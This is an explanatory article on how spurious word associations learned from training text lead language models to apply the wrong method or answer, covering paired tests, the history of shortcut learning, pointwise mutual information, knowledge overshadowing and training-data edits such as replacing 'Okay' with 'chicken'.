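# Spurious word associations in language models that override task-specific reasoning

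## What it means for a word to override a task

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn from enormous amounts of text which words tend to go with which topics, methods and answers. Much of their usefulness depends on these associations, but the associations can also lead a model to give the answer that usually goes with a word in the question when the question calls for a different one. *Memorize Theorems, Not Instances* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the phrase "right angle" in geometry problems pushes models towards Pythagoras' theorem even when no angle measures 90 degrees. The best-known case in everyday advice comes from *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). When asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, most models recommend walking, even though the car has to be there to be washed.

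### From text to answer

A language model handles text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of words converted into numbers. Given some text, the model computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The software picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The choice is usually partly random, so the same prompt can produce a right answer in one run and a wrong answer in another.

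In pretraining, a language model predicts each token in a vast body of text from the tokens before it. The penalty for each prediction is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The penalty is zero if *p* is 1 and grows as *p* gets smaller. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to reduce the penalty. This favors learning any pattern that improves the predictions, whether it is a rule of algebra or just the fact that two words often appear on the same page. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on chosen examples, or with rewards for good responses, and shapes how it handles questions and instructions.

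Since late 2024 developers have also released reasoning models, which they train to write out intermediate steps before answering. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that these systems have brought particular improvement in mathematics, coding and science. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), the journalist John Pavlus calls the science of what these steps amount to "far from settled". The model produces the steps token by token, as it does all its text, so in principle a misleading word can distort any of them.

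### Associations, cues and overrides

An association is a learned link between a word and something that usually goes with it, such as a topic or a method. It is spurious if it often held in training but does not determine the correct answer to the current task. The cue is the word, phrase or number in the prompt that triggers the association. An override occurs when the model's answer follows from the association rather than from the facts stated in the task.

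Suppose a model is given a geometry question about a curved metal sheet with 200 pins normal to its surface, and must say what follows about the pins. In geometry, "normal" means perpendicular, so each pin stands at a right angle to the surface where it enters. The model instead replies that the pins vary around an average in a bell-shaped curve, with about 68 percent of them within one standard deviation. This is a decent description of the normal distribution, but it doesn't answer the question. The cue is "normal", perhaps along with the number 200, which is also common in statistics.

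An association is spurious only relative to a task. The link from "normal" to means and standard deviations helps a model answer a statistics question about exam marks, but the same link spoils its answer to the question about the pins. Deleting the link would make the model worse at statistics, so nobody can fix the problem by drawing up a list of bad associations and removing them.

"Shortcut" is the wider term, since a shortcut need not involve a word. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses it for decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under more demanding conditions, and describes related problems in animal psychology and education. More generally, a shortcut is any rule that gives right answers on familiar data without doing the intended task. For example, "choose the longest option" is a shortcut in many multiple-choice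 exams.

### The paired test

One bell-curve answer is weak evidence that the word "normal" overrode the task, because chance plays a part in every answer and several other faults produce the same output. A single right answer is no better as evidence that the model reasoned about the task. A model that has only learned to say "perpendicular" whenever a question contains "normal" and an object with a surface will also answer the pins question correctly.

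A paired test uses two nearly identical prompts that differ by one small edit that changes the correct answer, and a model passes only if its answer changes accordingly. The second version of the invented question keeps the sheet and the pins but describes the pin *lengths* as normal, which makes the bell curve the right answer. A model that talks about bell curves in both versions has failed to apply a condition that holds in the first, where "normal" describes how the pins stand to a surface. This error is a miss. A model that answers "perpendicular" both times has applied the geometrical sense where it does not hold, which is an over-application.

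Li, Zhang and colleagues put this into numbers. Let *p*<sub>A</sub> be the probability that the model acts on the condition when it holds, and *p*<sub>R</sub> the probability that it still does so after the edit has removed the condition. The miss rate is then 1 − *p*<sub>A</sub> and the over-application rate is *p*<sub>R</sub>. Their measure of selectivity is

*S* = *p*<sub>A</sub> − *p*<sub>R</sub>

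which is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for any model whose answer ignores the edit. Take the model that always says "perpendicular". On an ordinary test, made up only of questions in which the condition holds, it scores 100 percent. Its selectivity is zero, and its accuracy over both halves of the pairs, (1 + *S*)/2, is 50 percent, no better than a coin toss. In general the ordinary score exceeds the paired one by half the difference between the over-application rate and the miss rate. So ordinary testing flatters a model exactly when the model over-applies more often than it misses. To estimate the probabilities, the researchers drew seven answers to each prompt.

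A second kind of pair changes only the cue. Replacing "normal" with "perpendicular" in the question about the pins does not change the correct answer. If the bell curve then disappears from the model's replies, the word "normal" was responsible for it.

An earlier version of this idea appears in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020), which proposed that experts make small changes to test items so that the correct label changes. The paper distinguishes this from adversarial examples, in which someone alters the input to change the model's answer without changing the correct one. A pair that changes only the cue is closer to an adversarial example. The two designs are complementary, since contrast sets test whether the model responds to the fact that matters, while cue-only pairs test whether it responds to a word that should not matter. Both measure behaviour,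 and Li, Zhang and colleagues say explicitly that their results are not a claim about the model's internal computation.

### Failures that look like an override

A model may fail a task simply because it doesn't know the method. Asking for the method separately can check this. *CORE* (2025), a paper on training models to apply mathematical concepts, gives an example with OpenAI's GPT-4o and the rational root theorem. According to the theorem, if a fraction *a*/*b* in lowest terms solves a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, then *a* divides the constant term and *b* divides the leading coefficient. GPT-4o restated the theorem correctly, but when the problem swapped numerator and denominator, it reasoned as if they were in their usual places and judged wrongly. It knew the theorem but failed to use it. This single example doesn't show how often such failures happen.

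In a calculation slip, the model chooses the right method but makes an error in carrying it out, such as picking the right theorem and then writing that 3 × 8 is 26. Slips should probably vary when the prompt is run again, while an override should recur as long as the cue is there. However, some apparent slips may be small overrides. *Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving* (2025) examined solution attempts on 30 questions from MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems, and describes models that carry out even single steps unreliably, often influenced by spurious correlations.

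Agreeing with the user is different from following a word association. If the prompt adds "I'm fairly sure this is about the bell curve", the model may be going along with the user's opinion rather than reacting to the word "normal". Deleting the opinion and asking again will usually show whether it caused the answer.

Sometimes the problem is an ambiguous prompt. "Are these pins normal?" has at least three fair readings, one of which is whether they are ordinary pins, and none of the three should be marked wrong. To address this, Li, Zhang and colleagues first had five people judge every version of each scenario. At least four of the five had to agree on the better action, and scenarios in which both actions stayed acceptable were dropped. Only 100 of 141 candidates passed the whole procedure, which suggests that clean pairs are hard to write.

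### History up to 2024

This worry predates computers. In the early 1900s, a horse named Clever Hans answered arithmetic questions at exhibitions around Germany by tapping a hoof, and in 1904 a commission of 13 people found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied the conditions one at a time, in effect running a paired test in which only the cue changed. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner, but only 2 of 35 when he could not. He also needed a questioner who knew the answer. Pfungst concluded that the horse was watching for a slight change in posture and expression that people make unintentionally when the taps reach the right number.

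Humans have a similar problem called the Einstellung effect, in which a practised method blocks a better one. In experiments Abraham Luchins published in 1942, people who had practised a roundabout method for measuring water with three jars mostly kept using it when adding the contents of two jars would have worked.

In language technology, the problem appeared in natural language inference, where a system gets two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. Researchers had built large datasets for this task, including SNLI and MultiNLI, by paying crowd workers to write the hypotheses. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, although the task makes no sense without the premise. Always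 guessing the most common label would give about 35 percent accuracy, but the classifier reached 67 percent on SNLI and between 52 and 54 percent on MultiNLI.

Workers often contradicted a sentence by negating it, which is the quickest way, so "nobody", "never" and "nothing" became signs of contradiction. "Cat" did too, probably because so many of the photographs behind SNLI showed dogs. Gururangan and colleagues then split the test questions into those their classifier could solve without the premise and those it could not. The best of three systems that also saw the premise scored 93.4 percent on the first group in SNLI and 72.7 percent on the second. The researchers stress that no single example in the data was wrong. The spurious associations came from a skew in the collection as a whole.

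The problem extends beyond those two datasets. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) cites work by Poliak and colleagues, also from 2018, in which models that saw only the hypothesis did better than always guessing the most common label on six of ten datasets. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that models can also predict labels from the hypothesis alone when language models, rather than crowd workers, write the hypotheses.

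McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, tested whether systems use a specific shortcut, which is to judge that a hypothesis follows from a premise whenever all its words occur in the premise. The rule correctly infers "The actor paid the judge" from "The judge was paid by the actor", but it also wrongly infers "The doctor paid the actor" from "The doctor was paid by the actor". In MultiNLI's training data, 2,158 examples supported the rule and 261 contradicted it, so training gave a system little reason to learn anything better. Their test set, HANS, contains 30,000 sentence pairs, half of which fit this rule or one of two narrower versions of it and half of which break it. Four systems trained on MultiNLI were nearly perfect on the pairs where the rule gives the right answer, but mostly scored below 10 percent on the rest, where chance would give 50. Crowd workers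 also found the sentences hard, but their accuracy was about the same on both halves (75 and 77 percent), so the shortcut does not explain their errors.

Adding HANS-like examples to the training data largely repaired the scores, but it could also introduce new errors. In one experiment, McCoy and colleagues left out the passive sentences from which the hypothesis follows and kept those from which it does not. BERT, the strongest of the four systems, then got every example of the omitted kind wrong. It had probably learned the overly broad rule that nothing follows from a passive sentence.

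*Deceptive Semantic Shortcuts on Reasoning Chains* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) introduced EUREQA, a test used on chatbots. When asked who produced the film *Gardener of Eden* and also acted in *J. Edgar*, ChatGPT correctly named Leonardo DiCaprio. It also nearly always named him when given only the two titles and the word "actor", without a question. When the researchers replaced *J. Edgar* with a chain of descriptions that identified the film indirectly, ChatGPT answered "Adam Sandler", possibly because it associated "Eden" with "Adam".

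EUREQA consists of 2,991 questions that replace names with descriptions, so the solver has to work back from the last clue. On the hard five-step questions, GPT-4 scored 61.9 percent, even with two worked examples in the prompt. Two doctoral students with access to a database averaged 95 percent on a sample of 50. In one error, GPT-4 took "the founder of a rocket company" to be Elon Musk, although the other clues required Jeff Bezos. GPT-4 also did better the more closely the names in a question resembled the answer. The researchers attribute this to reliance on association, which is plausible, but the evidence is only a correlation, and questions full of closely related names may be easier for other reasons. Their test of whether GPT-4 was missing the necessary knowledge is more convincing. They added the relevant facts to the prompt for 300 of the questions, always including the right candidate,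 and GPT-4 scored 62.0 percent, about the same as without them.

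## How training text produces the associations

Two words are associated when they occur together more often than chance would produce, and pointwise mutual information measures by how much. For a word *x* and an answer *y* it is

PMI(*x*, *y*) = log<sub>2</sub> [ P(*x*, *y*) / (P(*x*) · P(*y*)) ]

where P(*x*) is the share of texts that contain the word, P(*y*) the share that contain the answer, and P(*x*, *y*) the share that contain both. If the two have nothing to do with each other, the ratio is 1 and the score is 0. Each doubling of the ratio adds one bit.

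Suppose some training text contains 1,000,000 geometry problems with solutions. The word "tangent" occurs in 10,000 of them, 50,000 have the answer 90 degrees, and 8,000 have both. Since 5 percent of all the problems have the answer 90 degrees, we would expect 500 of the "tangent" problems to have it by chance. The actual number, 8,000, is 16 times that, so the score is 4 bits.

This link makes sense because a tangent to a circle is perpendicular to the radius at the point where they meet, and many problems ask for that angle. "90 degrees" is the right answer to 80 percent of the "tangent" problems, but it is wrong for the other 2,000, which might ask for the angle between two tangents drawn from the same point. The score can't be used to distinguish the two groups because it is 4 bits for every problem that contains the word.

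The training penalty shows why a model would learn the link anyway. Suppose the model only has to predict whether the answer is 90 degrees, with the penalty measured in bits. If it always gives 90 degrees a probability of 5 percent, its average penalty on "tangent" problems is 3.47 bits. Raising that probability to 80 percent whenever it sees "tangent" lowers the penalty to 0.72 bits, and working out the geometry perfectly lowers it to zero. The word alone therefore gives 79 percent of the possible reduction. Once a model has learned the word, little penalty is left to push it to learn the geometry, though this doesn't prove that a real network learns the word first.

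A link can score high and still have little effect on a model if it is rare. A word that occurs in only one problem, whose answer is 90 degrees, scores 4.3 bits, higher than "tangent", but one example hardly changes a model. Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, derive a limit on how strongly training can adjust any one link in a simplified network. The limit is proportional to how often the words occur, multiplied by the gap between the model's current prediction and the true share in the training text. Training can therefore correct common links strongly, but it corrects a rare exception only weakly, even if the model is badly wrong about it.

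### Groups of words

A single word is rarely the whole cue. Church and Hanks proposed pointwise mutual information for pairs of words in 1990, and Sun and colleagues extended it to subsequences, which are tokens that appear in a given order but not necessarily next to each other. Their score for a subsequence *s* in the prompt and an output *o* is

Ψ(*o*, *s*) = log [ P(*o* appears in the output, given that *s* is in the prompt) / P(*o* appears in the output) ]

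With the numbers from the "tangent" example, this is log(0.80/0.05). The ratio is still 16, but the probabilities now describe what a model writes rather than what its training text contains.

In one example, the language model Olmo-7B has to name a successful singer who was born in New York and whose name begins with "El". Elvis Crespo would fit, but the model writes "Elton John", who was not born there. Adding the sentence "he never watched the Lion King" makes "Elton John" even more likely. John composed songs for the film, and his name and the film's title are associated even when the word "never" comes between them.

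If all the subsequences in a prompt acted independently, their scores would add up, and the wrong answer would win whenever its total was higher than the right one's. If its lead were large, the model would confidently make the same error on every run. If the totals were nearly equal, random token sampling would decide the answer. Scores can't literally add this way, though the picture is helpful. If "radius" on its own doubled the chance of a 90-degree answer, adding its score to that of "tangent" would give a probability of 160 percent. Sun and colleagues present the argument as an intuition, not a rigorous proof.

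The method for finding a trigger starts from a prompt that has produced a known error. It makes 512 variants of the prompt by randomly swapping tokens for similar ones, such as "died" or "married" for "born". It then estimates how much the presence of each original token raises the chance of the error. It keeps the 20 tokens that raise it most, tries adding one more token to each, and repeats the process to build longer combinations.

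To test the triggers, the researchers kept half the tokens of each prompt and replaced the rest with random tokens or text from other models. The original error returned in an average of 46.5 percent of cases for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 42.5 percent for Olmo-7B. With the best standard method, which scores each token separately, the figures were 19.8 and 27.5 percent, respectively. Results varied widely between tasks. On one set of numerical questions, the error returned more than half the time with every method, so the models were probably prone to that wrong answer regardless of which words were kept.

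When asked to summarise a research paper from its link alone, GPT-4o described a different paper, "Adam", a famous paper on training neural networks. The search identified fragments of the link as the trigger, and GPT-4o still named Adam when those fragments appeared among random words.

Olmo's developers have published its training text, so Sun and colleagues could search it for the associations. For each trigger, they calculated the share of training documents containing it that also contained the wrong output. This share had a correlation of 0.72 with how reliably the trigger reproduced the error, so it statistically accounts for about half of the variation in reliability. This is good evidence that the associations come from the training text, although nobody tested whether changing the text would change the errors.

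### Common facts that hide rarer ones

When a model answers "Kim Jong Un" to a question about a famous singer in North Korea, "North Korea" has influenced the answer more than "singer" has. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls this knowledge overshadowing and measures how it grows with imbalance in the training data.

Researchers trained language models from scratch on artificial sequences of randomly chosen tokens, so that they knew exactly how often each "fact" occurred. The facts came in pairs that shared most of their tokens but differed in one distinguishing part and in the correct answer. One fact in each pair appeared *P* times as often as the other, with *P* set to values from 2 to 100. After training, the researchers prompted the models for the rarer fact and measured how often they gave the more common fact's answer instead.

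The outcome is the relative hallucination rate *R*. It is the share of rare-fact prompts that get the common answer, divided by the share of common-fact prompts that the model answers correctly. If these shares are 45 and 90 percent, *R* is 0.5. The division prevents a model from looking good merely because it never learned the common fact. The measured rates followed the formula

*R*(*P*) = α log(*P*/*P*<sub>c</sub>)

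The constant α sets how steeply the rate rises, and *P*<sub>c</sub> is the ratio at which the fitted line reaches zero. Both come from fitting the data.

Because of the logarithm, multiplying *P* by a given factor adds the same amount to *R* whatever the starting ratio, so going from 5:1 to 10:1 raises *R* as much as going from 50:1 to 100:1. In the "tangent" example, *P* would be 4 if the 2,000 exceptions all shared one other answer. With invented values of α = 0.1, *P*<sub>c</sub> = 1 and logarithms to base 2, *R* would be 0.2 when *P* is 4 and 0.3 when *P* is 8. The rate of wrong answers can't exceed 100 percent, so the line can't rise forever, and the formula should be trusted only in roughly the range the researchers tested.

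Zhang and colleagues found the same kind of formula for two other quantities. One is the length of the prompt relative to the part that distinguishes it. They count one distinguishing token out of seven in "A famous singer in North Korea is", and errors increase as the distinguishing part makes up less of the prompt. The other is model size. Larger models made more of these errors, up to 13 billion parameters, the largest size tested.

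The researchers then used the fitted formulas to predict the error rates of existing models fine-tuned on made-up facts about places, times, gender and logic. The predictions were off by an average of 8.0 percent of the measured rate, which would be 4 percentage points for a measured rate of 50 percent. This is impressive for formulas fitted to meaningless tokens, but the fine-tuning data had the same controlled pairs as the original experiment. In ordinary text, the same fact appears in countless wordings, and nobody can count *P* accurately. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also had no access to the training text of models such as GPT-4o. The law can therefore predict the direction of the effect in ordinary models, but it can't give a usable estimate of its size.

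All the training facts in these experiments were correct, so filtering out false statements wouldn't have removed the problem. It came from the proportions in the data, as it did in the inference datasets that crowd workers wrote. Even when a fact appears thousands of times in training, a model may replace it with a similar one that appears a hundred times as often.

### The wrong key and the wrong relation

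Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, offer a theory of how such imbalances decide a particular answer. They describe the model as if it worked in two steps. It identifies a key, which is a conspicuous feature of the prompt much like a cue, and then retrieves the task or relation that goes with the key. Since the model isn't certain of either, its answer is a weighted mixture:

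P(*y* | *z*) = Σ P(*k*, *t* | *z*) · P(*y* | *z*; *k*, *t*)

The probability of answer *y* to prompt *z* is a sum over all combinations of a key *k* and a task *t*. Each combination contributes the probability that it is the right reading of the prompt, times the probability of *y* under that reading. Before the prompt is taken into account, a combination's weight depends on how often its key occurred in pretraining and how often the task accompanied that key.

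This can cause two kinds of error. In key selection bias, the model relies on the wrong feature of the prompt because that feature is more common. Hu and colleagues explain the car wash error this way, with the model relying on "50 metres" instead of "car wash". In task retrieval bias, the model identifies the relevant subject but retrieves its usual relation. Their example is a prompt that describes a physicist who did *not* formulate special relativity and offers Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein as candidates. A model may name Einstein despite the "not" because the relation between him and special relativity is so common.

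In the theory's general form, a shortcut prevails if its initial advantage is larger than any correction the prompt can supply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the misleading key is 5 times as common as the right one and that its task goes with it 4 times as strongly. The shortcut then starts with odds of 20 to 1. If the rest of the prompt favours the correct reading by a factor of 8, the odds are still 2.5 to 1 for the shortcut, which wins about 71 percent of the time. If the factor is 40, the odds become 2 to 1 in favour of the right answer.

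The main theorem is much narrower, because it assumes that only two keys are involved and that the prompt does not shift the balance between them. Under those assumptions only frequency can determine the outcome, so the theorem mostly restates what it assumes. Hu and colleagues say the assumptions suit keys that rarely appeared together in pretraining. If two keys often appeared together, the model may have learned which one matters in that combination. This leads to the useful prediction that unusual combinations of familiar words should cause the most errors. But Hu and colleagues could not measure the pretraining frequencies for commercial models, and they present their results as evidence about behaviour, without claiming to have observed the two steps.

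The main test consists of 2,925 questions about pairs of scientists with very similar biographies. Each question gives a description that fits both scientists and adds one fact that rules out one of them. When the prompt included only the two names with the question, error rates ranged from 2.5 percent (Gemini 3.1 Pro) to 37.2 percent (DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning). Gemini helped write the questions, so its low error rate deserves some caution. When the prompt also included both scientists' profiles, no model erred more than 3.4 percent of the time.

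The researchers also tested whether the models knew the decisive facts, using two separate checks. In its more thorough setting, GPT-5.2 had passed both checks in 53 percent of its errors. Across all models and settings, the models failed both checks in no more than 5.5 percent of errors. Most models therefore had at least part of the knowledge they needed but failed to use it in the comparison, just as GPT-4 failed to use the missing facts on EUREQA when they were added to the prompt.

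### Fame and specific links

Hu and colleagues found that every model in every setting made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous scientist. If raw frequency were the deciding factor, models should have made more errors on those questions. They scored fame using the views, length and external links of each scientist's Wikipedia page, and the wrong candidate was the more famous one in 61.3 percent of the questions. GPT-5.2 in its thorough setting had an error rate of 8.2 percent when the wrong candidate was more famous and 13.5 percent otherwise. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 in its quicker setting, the rates were 17.4 and 34.2 percent.

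Hu and colleagues conclude that the shortcut is a link between a particular person and a particular attribute, such as an award or an institution, rather than a general preference for famous names. A simpler explanation for part of the result may be that models know more about famous people, so they can more easily recognize when a famous candidate doesn't fit the decisive fact. This fits well with the finding that errors were less frequent when at least one of the two scientists was in the top 1 percent for fame. Under either explanation, the finding counts against the simplest version of the theory, in which models choose the more common name.

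In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) seem at first to have found the opposite. They asked older models, including GPT-3.5, to name the directors of films, the performers of songs and the birthplaces of basketball players. About 40 to 70 percent of GPT-3.5's wrong answers, depending on the subject, were more popular than the correct one, measured by how many language editions of Wikipedia had a page on each.

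That range includes figures below half, and the detailed results are mixed. For basketball players, GPT-3.5 defaulted to a few well-known cities, and the typical wrong answer had 186 such pages against 75 for the right one. For films the pattern was reversed, with 5 pages for the typical wrong director and 21 for the right one. The question format also matters. A model that hasn't learned a player's birthplace can name any city in the world, and a big one is a sensible guess. In the scientist questions, the model had to choose between two names and had usually learned something relevant about both.

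The two studies agree more about specific links. In 20 to 40 percent of the errors that Ni and colleagues examined, the wrong answer shared more Wikipedia articles with the question's subject than the right answer did. For instance, a model might name a film's producer as its director. For films and songs, models were also more confident in a wrong answer the more often it appeared alongside the subject, even after the researchers accounted for the popularity of both. This effect was largely absent for basketball players, who rarely share an article with their birthplace.

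### Changing the training text

Most of this evidence comes from artificial facts or from correlations in real text. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) instead edited real training text and trained a model on the result. They worked with base models, which are pretrained but not fine-tuned, and studied a helpful association between the opening words of an answer and careful reasoning.

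The base model Olmo-3-7B solved 42 percent of the problems in MATH-500 with no supplied opening. When the researchers started each answer with a full stop, a blank line and the word "Okay", it solved 78 percent. A version trained further with rewards for correct answers solved 75 percent. "Okay" contains no hint about mathematics, and longer answers alone don't explain the gain, since some other openings produced answers about twice as long but scored worse than no opening. Much of what the reward training did was make the useful opening more likely, from 14 to 65 percent in the researchers' own training run. Openings also affect other behaviour, such as whether a model refuses a request.

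The association probably originated in mid-training, the last part of pretraining, when developers use a smaller and more carefully chosen collection of text. Olmo-3-7B's collection included worked reasoning written by other language models, and 83 percent of these texts began with "Okay". To test the connection, Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a mid-training collection of 10 billion tokens. They then repeated the training from the same starting point, with the texts in the same order.

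When its answer started with "Chicken", the model trained on the original text solved 2.4 percent of the problems. In response to a factorisation problem, it made up a new problem about chicken nuggets. The model trained on the edited text solved 37.2 percent with the same opening and still used "chicken" to mean the bird in other contexts. Starting an answer with "Okay" continued to work as well, apparently because the association had partly formed before mid-training. But the model almost never produced that opening by itself. The probability of "Okay" after the blank line fell from 0.15 to about 5 in 10 million.

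In a further experiment, Wang and colleagues changed an instruction in the prompt to test whether "think step by step", a standard request for getting a language model to reason, works because of its meaning. They replaced "step by step" in the mid-training text with "duck duck goose", the name of a children's game, and trained Olmo-3-7B on the result. They supplied no opening words for the answer in this experiment.

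| Instruction in the prompt | MATH-500 score, original text | MATH-500 score, edited text |
|---|---|---|
| "Think step by step" | 12% | 15% |
| "Think duck duck goose" | 6% | 17% |

After the edit, the nonsense instruction worked at least as well as the sensible one. The scores are low, and "step by step" gained 3 points even though the edit had removed it from the text, so perhaps 3 of the 11 points that "duck duck goose" gained have some other cause. The other 8 points are hard to explain without a learned association. Meaning may still play a part, because "step by step" kept its effect in a model that had not seen the phrase during mid-training. Earlier training, in which the phrase appeared in its ordinary sense, may have been enough.

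The same process that ties "tangent" to 90 degrees can therefore tie a phrase to careful work, and fine-tuning on worked solutions can add more associations. Whether such an association helps depends on where the word appears. Olmo-3-7B solved about 70 percent of the problems when Wang and colleagues inserted "Okay" at the start of the first or second paragraph of an answer, but only 23 to 30 percent when they inserted it in the third to sixth paragraph. Without the word, the model solved 38 percent in that test.

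The experiments also point to a risk in synthetic data, which is training text written by language models. People begin worked solutions in many different ways, but models tend to repeat themselves, and this repetition builds strong links. Developers could use this on purpose by pairing a chosen phrase with behaviour they want to call up later. They could just as easily create links without noticing, as happened with the inference datasets in which model-written hypotheses gave away the label. It is less clear how common such links are across models. Wang and colleagues edited the training text of only two model families, Olmo and SmolLM3. Both had trained on synthetic reasoning, and the researchers expect the effect to be especially strong in models trained this way. None of the openings they tried worked on Llama-3.1-8B.

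## Technical terms that call up the wrong theorem or method

Suppose a carpenter joins two boards, 5 and 6 feet long, at one end. The problem says that he checked the plans to get the right angle, which is 60 degrees, and asks how far apart the free ends are. "Right angle" only means the correct angle here, but it is also the usual sign of a problem about Pythagoras' theorem. Pythagoras gives √(5² + 6²) = √61, or about 7.81 feet. The correct method is the law of cosines,

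*c*² = *a*² + *b*² − 2*ab* cos *C*

where *C* is the angle between the sides *a* and *b*. The cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5, so *c*² = 25 + 36 − 30 = 31, and the ends are about 5.57 feet apart. The answer from Pythagoras is 40 percent too long.

When *C* is 90 degrees, the last term of the law of cosines is zero, so a solver can drop it and get Pythagoras' theorem. Peng and colleagues divide the use of a theorem into three steps: checking its conditions, matching its parts to the objects in the problem, and carrying it out. A model that goes straight from "right angle" to adding squares skips the first two steps. It may still do the third perfectly, so its arithmetic won't reveal the skipped steps.

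The matching can fail even when the condition holds. If the 6-foot board is the longest side of a right triangle and the 5-foot board is one of the shorter sides, the missing side is √(36 − 25) = √11, or about 3.32 feet. A model that adds the squares gets 7.81 again, because it has treated the longest side as one of the shorter sides.

### Varying the angle

To test the first step, Peng and colleagues asked models whether Pythagoras' theorem applies to a triangle and varied the size of its angle *B*. They recorded P(Yes) − P(No), the probability of the answer "Yes" minus that of "No". A perfect model would score close to 1 when *B* is 90 degrees and close to −1 at every other angle. The researchers then repeated the questions with wording that contained "right angle" whatever the size of *B*. The experiment combines both kinds of paired test because it varies both the deciding fact and the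 cue.

The models often leaned towards "Yes" at other angles too, and they were highly sensitive to the added phrase. Peng and colleagues show this in a set of curves but don't sum up the shift in a number, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size. The misleading questions also have to be worded to rule out a right angle at another corner, since a triangle in which *B* is 60 degrees can have one, and "Yes" would then be correct. The test measures only a one-word answer, and a model that leans towards "Yes" might still use the 60-degree angle correctly once it starts writing out a solution.

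A second experiment tested the matching step with the word "tangent". The problem described a circle with centre *O*, a diameter *AC*, another point *B* on the circle, and a line *AP* that touches the circle at *A*. The models had to say whether various angles were 90 degrees. Angle *OAP* is 90 degrees because it lies between the tangent and a radius. Angle *ABC* is also 90 degrees, because lines from the two ends of a diameter to any other point on the circle meet at a right angle.

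The models also assigned 90 degrees to angles such as *BAP* and *BCO*, which is impossible. *BCO* is an acute angle in the right triangle *ABC*, and *BAP* could only be 90 degrees if *B* and *C* were the same point. The words "tangent" and "circle" appear whichever angle the question names, so a model has to keep track of the letters.

### Training on worked solutions

In the tangent experiment, training on worked solutions made the errors worse. Peng and colleagues think this is because a worked solution shows a theorem in use but not when it doesn't apply. A model can learn to reproduce such solutions from the words that usually accompany the theorem.

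They propose training on the theorems themselves instead. They extracted the names of the theorems used in existing solutions and prompted a language model to write an entry for each, with a definition, a list of conditions, a formal explanation, at least two examples and a counterexample in which a condition fails. This produced about 6,400 entries from the training problems of MATH, the collection MATH-500 was drawn from, and 3,800 from GeoQA, a collection of geometry questions with diagrams. They added more than 8,000 chains that combine two to five theorems.

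The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the models and tests.

| Model | Test | Before | After ordinary fine-tuning | After theorem-based fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | MATH-500 | 30.6 | 23.4 | 39.4 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | MATH-500 | 40.4 | 35.6 | 45.2 |
| Mistral-7B | MATH-500 | 40.6 | 44.4 | 55.0 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | LiveBench | 35.6 | 45.4 | 42.4 |
| Mistral-7B | LiveBench | 39.7 | 31.0 | 37.6 |
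| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | GeoQA | 49.5 | 38.8 | 66.9 |

Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the smallest LLaMA model's score on MATH-500 by 7.2 points but raised Mistral's. On LiveBench, another set of mathematics problems, it helped the small LLaMA model more than the theorems did, while Mistral did best with no extra training. The GeoQA result is striking because the model was trained only on text but had to answer questions about diagrams. Fine-tuning only the MLP layers worked about as well, which offers some evidence about where a network stores such rules. All these models are small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

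The gains don't prove that the models now check conditions. The theorem entries differ from worked solutions in several ways at once, since they also contain new explanations and examples, and Peng and colleagues don't report what happens when the counterexamples are left out. The tests also score only the final answer. In one of the paper's own examples, the theorem-trained model has to solve

(*x* − 3)³ + (*x* − 7)³ = (2*x* − 10)³

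and correctly answers 3, 5 and 7. But it expands the right-hand side wrongly, with 400*x* instead of 600*x*, and arrives at a cubic in which *x* has the coefficient 37.67 when it should have 71. Its next factorisation is only correct for 71. The right answer doesn't follow from the line above it.

The training entries have problems too. One describes a triangle *ABC* with a point *D* on side *BC* and gives the condition that *BD* bisects the angle at *B*, which is impossible because *BD* lies along a side of that angle. The language model that wrote the entry apparently mixed up its letters, the same error the training is supposed to correct. This is only one entry among thousands, but it makes it harder to credit the whole improvement to well-stated conditions.

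### Checking whether a lemma applies

A more direct approach is to train models to check whether a lemma is useful, as Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) did in *Reliable Use of Lemmas via Eligibility Reasoning and Section-Aware Reinforcement Learning*. A lemma is a proven statement used as a step in a larger proof. Their models received a statement and a candidate lemma, and had to decide first whether the lemma's conditions held and then whether its conclusion would help. The lemma counted as useful only if both answers were yes.

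One case concerns metrics, or ways of measuring length, on a group of transformations. The lemma required a metric to be "bi-invariant", meaning unchanged by multiplication from the left or the right. The metric in the statement was only "left-invariant", which is a weaker condition. An untrained model treated the two conditions as the same and accepted the lemma. The trained model detected the mismatch and rejected it.

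The training used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several answers and an algorithm makes the rewarded ones more likely. If the reward depends only on the final verdict, a wrong verdict counts against the whole answer, including a correct check of the conditions. Xu and colleagues used a method, RULES, that penalises only the faulty section when the labels show which one is faulty. They also added training examples in which a small edit to the statement broke one of the lemma's conditions.

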